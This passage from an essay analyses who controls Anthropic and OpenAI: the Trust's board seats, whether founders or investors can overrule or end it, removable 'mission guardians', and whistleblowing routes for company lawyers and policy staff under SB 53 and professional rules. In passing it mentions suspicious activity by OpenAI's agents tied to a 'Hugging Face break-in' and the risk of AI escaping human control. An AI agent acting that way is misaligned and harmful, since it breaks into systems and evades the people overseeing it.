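After that, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Only one group would come up for election each year, which slows down anyone trying to take over the company. A buyer who eventually won all three general seats would still face four directors chosen by the Trust, so the staggered terms would matter most if the Trust had also lost its stock. Anthropic planned for that too. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors would remain bound by the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to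 the mission obtained the Class T share.

Because the Trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, such as the requirement for an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The Trust, a body of outsiders meant to check management, has therefore had the side effect of making it easier for a senior manager to help choose directors.

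### Who can overrule or end the Trust

The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove the Trust's four directors, since Class F carries no vote on those seats. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees would act through Class E, which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as a vote on specified protections.

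Published accounts leave the conditions for these votes unclear. A power to reject an unsuitable trustee or director would be a modest safeguard. But if the founders and staff could replace the Trust's directors during a dispute over a model, executives could remove the people supervising them whenever the staff agreed. OpenAI's employees achieved much the same result in November 2023 by threatening to quit. A formal vote at least lets employees who side with the trustees say so without resigning.

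It is also uncertain whether investors can still end the Trust. In June 2026, Gioino reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate it and remove its directors, but loops found no such power in the charter as amended that September. Under that charter, converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes, so any power to end the Trust without its consent presumably lay in the private trust agreement.

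The listing has probably made that power harder for investors to use. If the threshold is 85% of the general vote, a figure reported before the listing, outside investors could not reach it without the founders, because they hold less than 50%. The founders would need about 70% of everyone else's votes in addition to their own. Amazon and Google, the big investors that critics of the 2023 design worried about, mainly hold stock without a general vote. Unless the trust agreement counts votes in some other way, the founders and investors can now each protect the Trust from the other.

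### What $2 million of stock can do in court

Listing made it far easier for stockholders to sue over the directors' balancing duty. In an unlisted company, plaintiffs would need 2% of the shares, but $2 million of stock is now enough, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion, so 2% would be around 340 million shares, worth $28 billion. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each could meet the $2 million threshold.

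A lawsuit against the directors would be hard to win, because the PBC statute protects almost any decision by informed directors who have no conflict of interest. Anthropic's stated benefit, the "responsible" development of AI, gives them more discretion. The company has argued since 2023 that it can only do good safety research if it builds frontier models and succeeds commercially, so directors could defend a risky release as serving the mission.

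Neither side has much precedent to rely on. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) names Warby Parker, Lemonade and Veeva Systems among the few listed PBCs, and none comes close to Anthropic in size. The likely lack of damages also makes such a case unattractive to lawyers paid a share of the winnings. The threshold is low for any investor, so a fund angry about lost profits can buy 24,100 shares as easily as a group worried about safety can.

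### The case for guardians who can be removed

The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people, such as Anthropic's trustees, who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. In a 2026 paper, they argue that such guardians should be removable.

They argue from incentives. Guardians who have no money at risk, and whom nobody can dismiss, lose little when they hurt the company. The first guardians may be sensible and get on with management, but they choose their successors, and the structure has to work for decades. Sooner or later, some guardian will cost investors a great deal. The investors will then fight back with whatever they have, and may leave the mission worse off than if the guardians had done nothing. But if investors can remove the guardians, the guardians will anticipate the fight and avoid provoking it, while still pushing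 the company some way toward its mission.

Fried and Reiter's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who picked their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades any disputes stayed private. In 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the license of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds. Gioino estimates that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value over the following months, although other causes may have contributed.

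In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business. Fried sees the same pattern in OpenAI's failed attempt to dismiss Altman.

This argument about incentives is decent but rests on very few cases. Fried and Reiter count three companies that have ever installed guardians of this kind, and Anthropic's guardians have not yet faced a serious conflict. The other two cases also fit a different explanation. Both boards acted abruptly against people who controlled the money or the staff, and might have done better with more preparation and more allies. The boards were also less secure than is assumed in the theory, since Unilever overrode one and OpenAI's employees forced out most of the other.

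A more basic objection is that the trustees, like other removable guardians, may give way on the decisions that matter most. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back off if investors "really don’t like what the guardians are planning to do", and investors will dislike few things more than shelving a model worth tens of billions of dollars. Investors' removal power also corrects only excessive caution. They have no reason to remove guardians who are too lax, because the public bears much of the harm from a dangerous model.

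Fried, speaking before the listing, preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because investors could end the Trust. If the founders can now block investors from doing so, Anthropic has partly lost the feature he liked. The founders would then be the people best placed to restrain the trustees. They have promised to give away most of their wealth and profess the same mission, but they also run the company and may be sure that their own model is safe.

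### A dangerous but profitable model at Anthropic

A majority of Anthropic's board could presumably order the company to hold back a lucrative model. The Trust's four directors could do so alone if all four seats were filled and they agreed, although Fried noted before the listing that some board decisions need a supermajority. Public stockholders could not vote them out, and a lawsuit over the lost profits would probably fail. The founders and employees would pose the serious threat to the decision, if their power to overrule the Trust extends to such a dispute.

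The case is harder if management wants to release the model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. Anthropic states in the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The charter's notice requirement for transferring a capable model may not cover an ordinary release to customers. To stop the release, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to intervene or replace them with people who would. If management still refused, the new majority might have to dismiss Dario Amodei, and would then risk a staff revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023.

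That is a slow way to stop a launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has explicit authority to halt one. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for the board to make the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic could easily fix this by giving the committee a written right to approve releases.

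If management, the board and the trustees all wrongly believed the model was safe, only stockholders could challenge how the directors had balanced the competing interests. An attorney general could still sue under unfair competition or nuisance law, as California's did in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, but Anthropic has no controlling charity whose assets the state must protect.

### Whether the trustees are equipped to judge

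In late October 2026 the Trust had four members. Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in the summer. The newest trustee, the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense and technology.

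Unlike Christiano, none of them is a specialist in AI alignment. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the Trust had strong expertise in foreign policy and economic disruption but less in the risk of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

How much this matters depends on what the trustees have to do. Choosing directors calls for judgment about people and a willingness to make unpopular decisions, and a former central banker has practice at both. The trustees also need to notice when a board has accepted a weak safety argument from management, though they don't need to test models themselves. By then the dispute may depend on technical evidence that Anthropic's own staff produced. The trustees' right to request resources could help if they used it to hire independent experts. Narasimhan's drug-industry background is also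 relevant, since drug companies routinely hold back products until they have evidence of safety.

The trustees' independence may be a bigger problem than their expertise. In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job influenced his work as a trustee. Still, a ban on holding Anthropic's stock does little to keep trustees disinterested if they can move straight into a senior post at the company. The trustees could adopt a waiting period for such moves. They could also give Cuéllar's seat, still empty in late October, to someone who studies how AI systems escape human control.

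## Lawyers and policy staff inside the companies

Directors and trustees can act only on the information they have, and most of it comes from the company's own staff. Lawyers draft the committee charters, the minutes and the disclosures to investors. Policy staff help write the company's promises to the public and its requests to lawmakers. Whether a warning about a dangerous model reaches the board can depend on one of these people.

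### The jobs

Corporate counsel work most closely with the structures that determine who controls the company. OpenAI's job posting *Counsel, Corporate* describes a lawyer who prepares board and committee meetings, drafts resolutions and governance charters, and handles share sales and securities disclosure. Applicants need a law degree, at least four years' experience and a California license, and the job pays $248,000 to $275,000 plus equity. Anthropic asks for at least ten years' experience for its equivalent post but accepts a license from any US state, according to General Catalyst's *Corporate Counsel*. Anthropic also asks its mergers lawyers to help with public company reporting. OpenAI's structure creates work that few technology companies have, so the company advertises for a specialist in nonprofit tax and governance (*Associate General Counsel, Non-Profit*).

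Product counsel, such as OpenAI's Senior Counsel, AI Product, advise the teams that build and launch models, so they may be the first lawyers to learn of a risky release. Anthropic offers $265,000 to $320,000 for this work and up to $335,000 for a Safety & Security Counsel. Its Frontier Counsel follows regulation of training data and computing, and advises researchers who study alignment or attack models to find their weaknesses.

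Safety lawyers have had more work since January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so a promise that a company once made voluntarily can now be legally binding.

Policy and government-affairs staff follow bills, meet legislators and write the company's positions. They don't need a law license, though some have one. Their work can change the law considerably. In 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments to SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, and the bill's author adopted many of them. The changes included dropping a proposed regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

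### Whom a company lawyer serves

A company lawyer's client is the company. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13, as quoted in University of Houston Law Center's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*, she represents the organization "acting through its duly authorized constituents", meaning the directors, officers and others who may speak for it. She doesn't represent the chief executive personally and has no separate duty to the mission or the public. States adopt their own versions of the Model Rules, and most lawyers at these two companies will have to follow California's.

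The State Bar of California's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) ordinarily require a lawyer to accept the organization's decisions on policy and operations, "including ones entailing serious risk". A lawyer who merely thinks a model is too dangerous to sell therefore has no professional right to block the sale.

If the interests of the company and an employee conflict, the company's lawyer must explain to the employee that she represents the company. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023) lets her represent both only if she follows the usual rules on conflicts of interest. The same problem could arise at OpenAI if a lawyer advised both the Foundation and the PBC, and the Foundation's safety committee blocked a model that the PBC wanted to sell.

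Equity gives company lawyers a financial interest in the launch too. The State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 21-0003* (2025) covers the conflicts that stock options create for in-house lawyers. It explains that in a typical lawyer-client relationship, a lawyer who takes a client's stock must offer fair terms, disclose her role in writing and advise the client to consult another lawyer. Those steps protect the client from its lawyer, but they do little to address the concern that she will review a profitable release too leniently.

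### A release that would break a safety commitment

Suppose a product counsel at Anthropic, licensed in California, learns that managers plan to release a model without a test that the company's published framework requires. She should first find out whether they intend to change the framework. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so managers may be able to fix the legal problem by weakening the framework. She could still argue against the change, but she might have no violation to report.

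If the framework stays as it is, the release would probably violate SB 53, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. California's Rule 1.13 requires a lawyer to act when she knows of conduct that she should recognize as illegal and likely to injure the company substantially. A $1 million penalty would hardly injure Anthropic, but a lawsuit like the one California brought over the Hugging Face break-in might. Even if the rule doesn't require her to act, the State Bar of California lets her take an important matter to higher authority.

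She would normally ask the managers to reconsider, then go to the general counsel and then the board. The board is usually the highest authority in a company, though the D.C. Bar notes that the law sometimes gives that role to others, such as the independent directors. At Anthropic, her report would reach the directors whom the Trust elected. At OpenAI, it should also reach Kolter, the safety committee's chair, who attends the PBC's board meetings.

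If the board hears her out and still approves the release, she can resign, and in some cases must. If the company fires her for going to the board, she must take the steps she thinks necessary to make sure the board knows about the firing. But she cannot tell the public or the attorney general what she learned. California allows a lawyer to reveal a client's secrets without consent only to prevent a crime that she reasonably believes is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. She must first try, if possible, to talk the client out of it, and she may reveal only what is necessary. Skipping a required safety test violates SB 53 but isn't in itself a crime, so she would probably have to stay silent even if she thought people would die.

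The Model Rule, as reproduced in IADC's *Materials for PLR Presentation*, is looser. It lets a lawyer disclose a clear violation of law that the board fails to deal with, but only to prevent "substantial injury to the organization". The exception protects the company from its managers, so injury to the public counts only if it also injures the company. Washington, D.C., where many policy lawyers work, has not adopted even this exception.

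Anthropic's listing adds a federal rule, 17 CFR Part 205, which covers lawyers who represent a company before the Securities and Exchange Commission, including those who advise on its filings. Such a lawyer must report evidence of a material breach of securities law or fiduciary duty to the chief legal officer or the chief executive. If she gets no adequate response, she must go to the audit committee, a committee of outside directors or the full board. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, the chief legal officer must either explain why he sees no violation or take reasonable steps to get the company to respond.

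A broken safety promise could fall under Part 205 if the company had told investors it was keeping the promise. The rule also permits the lawyer to go to the SEC to prevent serious financial injury to the company or its investors. Since the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, lawyers have argued over whether that permission overrides California's stricter duty of confidentiality, so she would need advice from her own lawyer before relying on it. The rule will apply to OpenAI's securities lawyers when the company files to sell shares to the public.

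### If a policy employee learns of the same plan

A policy employee without a law license has more freedom than a company lawyer to report outside the company. Part 205 doesn't apply to her, and FindLaw's *SEC Implements Attorney Conduct Rules* notes that the rule also excludes lawyers working in non-legal jobs at a company. Professional rules neither require her to warn the board nor forbid her to contact the attorney general.

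SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who maintains the safety framework may qualify, while a lobbyist probably doesn't. A protected employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors, or another protected employee who can investigate. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

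The company may not punish her for the report or use a contract to prevent it. If she sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass its reports to directors and officers every quarter. California's general whistleblower law protects colleagues outside SB 53's definition if they report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior. Neither law covers a leak to a journalist, and the general law lets employers act against staff who breach lawyer-client privilege. A policy employee who learned of the plan from a lawyer's memo should therefore be careful about handing over the memo.

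These protections address part of a complaint from June 2024. Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns (Platformer, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). The signatories also argued in the letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

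Going to the board may also be risky for employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing a memo about security with the board, as Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) recounts in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI later fired him but denied that his security concerns were the reason. A lawyer in his place could at least have cited a professional rule that allowed her to go to the board.

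### The exit agreements and the subpoenas

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or reveal the promise. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents Altman had signed that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Within days OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from the promise unless it was mutual. The threat could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out, since few would risk most of their savings. SB 53 now bars companies from using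 such an agreement to stop safety staff from going to the attorney general, though it doesn't give them a general right to criticize a former employer.

A company's litigation lawyers manage its outside law firms and discovery, the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit, as OpenAI's job posting for litigation counsel describes. In 2025, as part of discovery in Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy served the subpoena at his home in August, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

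Jason Kwon, responding for OpenAI, said that subpoenas are routine in litigation. He said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with him. Encode denied that Musk had funded it. OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was funding Encode, but the messages it demanded about a state safety bill had much less to do with his claims. Answering such a demand is also expensive for a group with a handful of staff. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

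### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, researchers who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside safety organizations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the attack.

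Their accounts appear in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said the company blamed the way he communicated with METR but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get her access removed afterward.

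OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that all three researchers had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

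Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company has not said what information the three mishandled. Wang's case differs from the other two, since even on her account she had access to an inbox that she no longer needed. The researchers' warning about a chilling effect doesn't depend on who is right, because if colleagues can't tell what contact with METR is permitted, their safest course is to say less to it.

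SB 53 might not help the three much. They may well count as protected staff, but the law's list of people they can report to does not include outside evaluators. They would have to show that they had also raised a qualifying concern with a superior or a government body, and that this contributed to their dismissal. Legislators could close the gap by protecting communications with evaluators a company has brought in.

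### Working inside or outside

The best argument for working inside a company is that staff learn about problems before the public does. OpenAI's staff saw suspicious activity from its agents weeks before the public heard of the Hugging Face attack, and a lawyer present at the time could have asked who had authority to restart the tests. In-house lawyers also draft the company's rules. If Anthropic's board decided to give its safety committee a written right to approve releases, one of them would probably write the first version and define what counted as a release.

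However, insiders' influence depends on executives wanting their advice. *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (Axios, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks, left in May 2024 and wrote that the company should spend much more of its effort on safety. OpenAI's leaders replied that they would delay releases if their safety standard required it. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what OpenAI's researchers could publish about risk. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, left that October (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*) for nonprofit policy work, where he expected more independence and freedom to publish. People who leave are more likely to speak publicly than satisfied staff, so these accounts probably make inside work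 look worse than it is.

Lawyers at an attorney general's office can demand documents and ask a judge to change how a company tests its models, which no insider can do. The California Attorney General's Office listed eight lawyers besides Bonta on its complaint against OpenAI, a small team against a company that can hire any law firm. They also start with much less information, and OpenAI's thin response to their subpoenas shows that this can last a long time. Nonprofits can't compel anyone to answer outside a lawsuit, but they can publish what they find. Their campaign preceded OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control.

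There seems to be no systematic comparison of what people achieve in these jobs, so choosing between them depends on individual cases and judgment. Working inside a company looks most valuable when its directors already want to be careful and need someone to put that into binding procedures. When the directors don't want to be careful, the attorney general's office is the better place to work, because its lawyers can act without the board's consent.

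The order of jobs matters more for lawyers than for policy staff. After Anthropic insiders warned in September 2026 that AI could end humanity, a House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that Congress should "act with urgency". A company lawyer who resigned over the same fears would still owe the company a duty of confidentiality, and conflict rules would bar her from opposing it in related cases without its consent. A lawyer who expects to sue these companies later would therefore do better to start at the attorney general's office.
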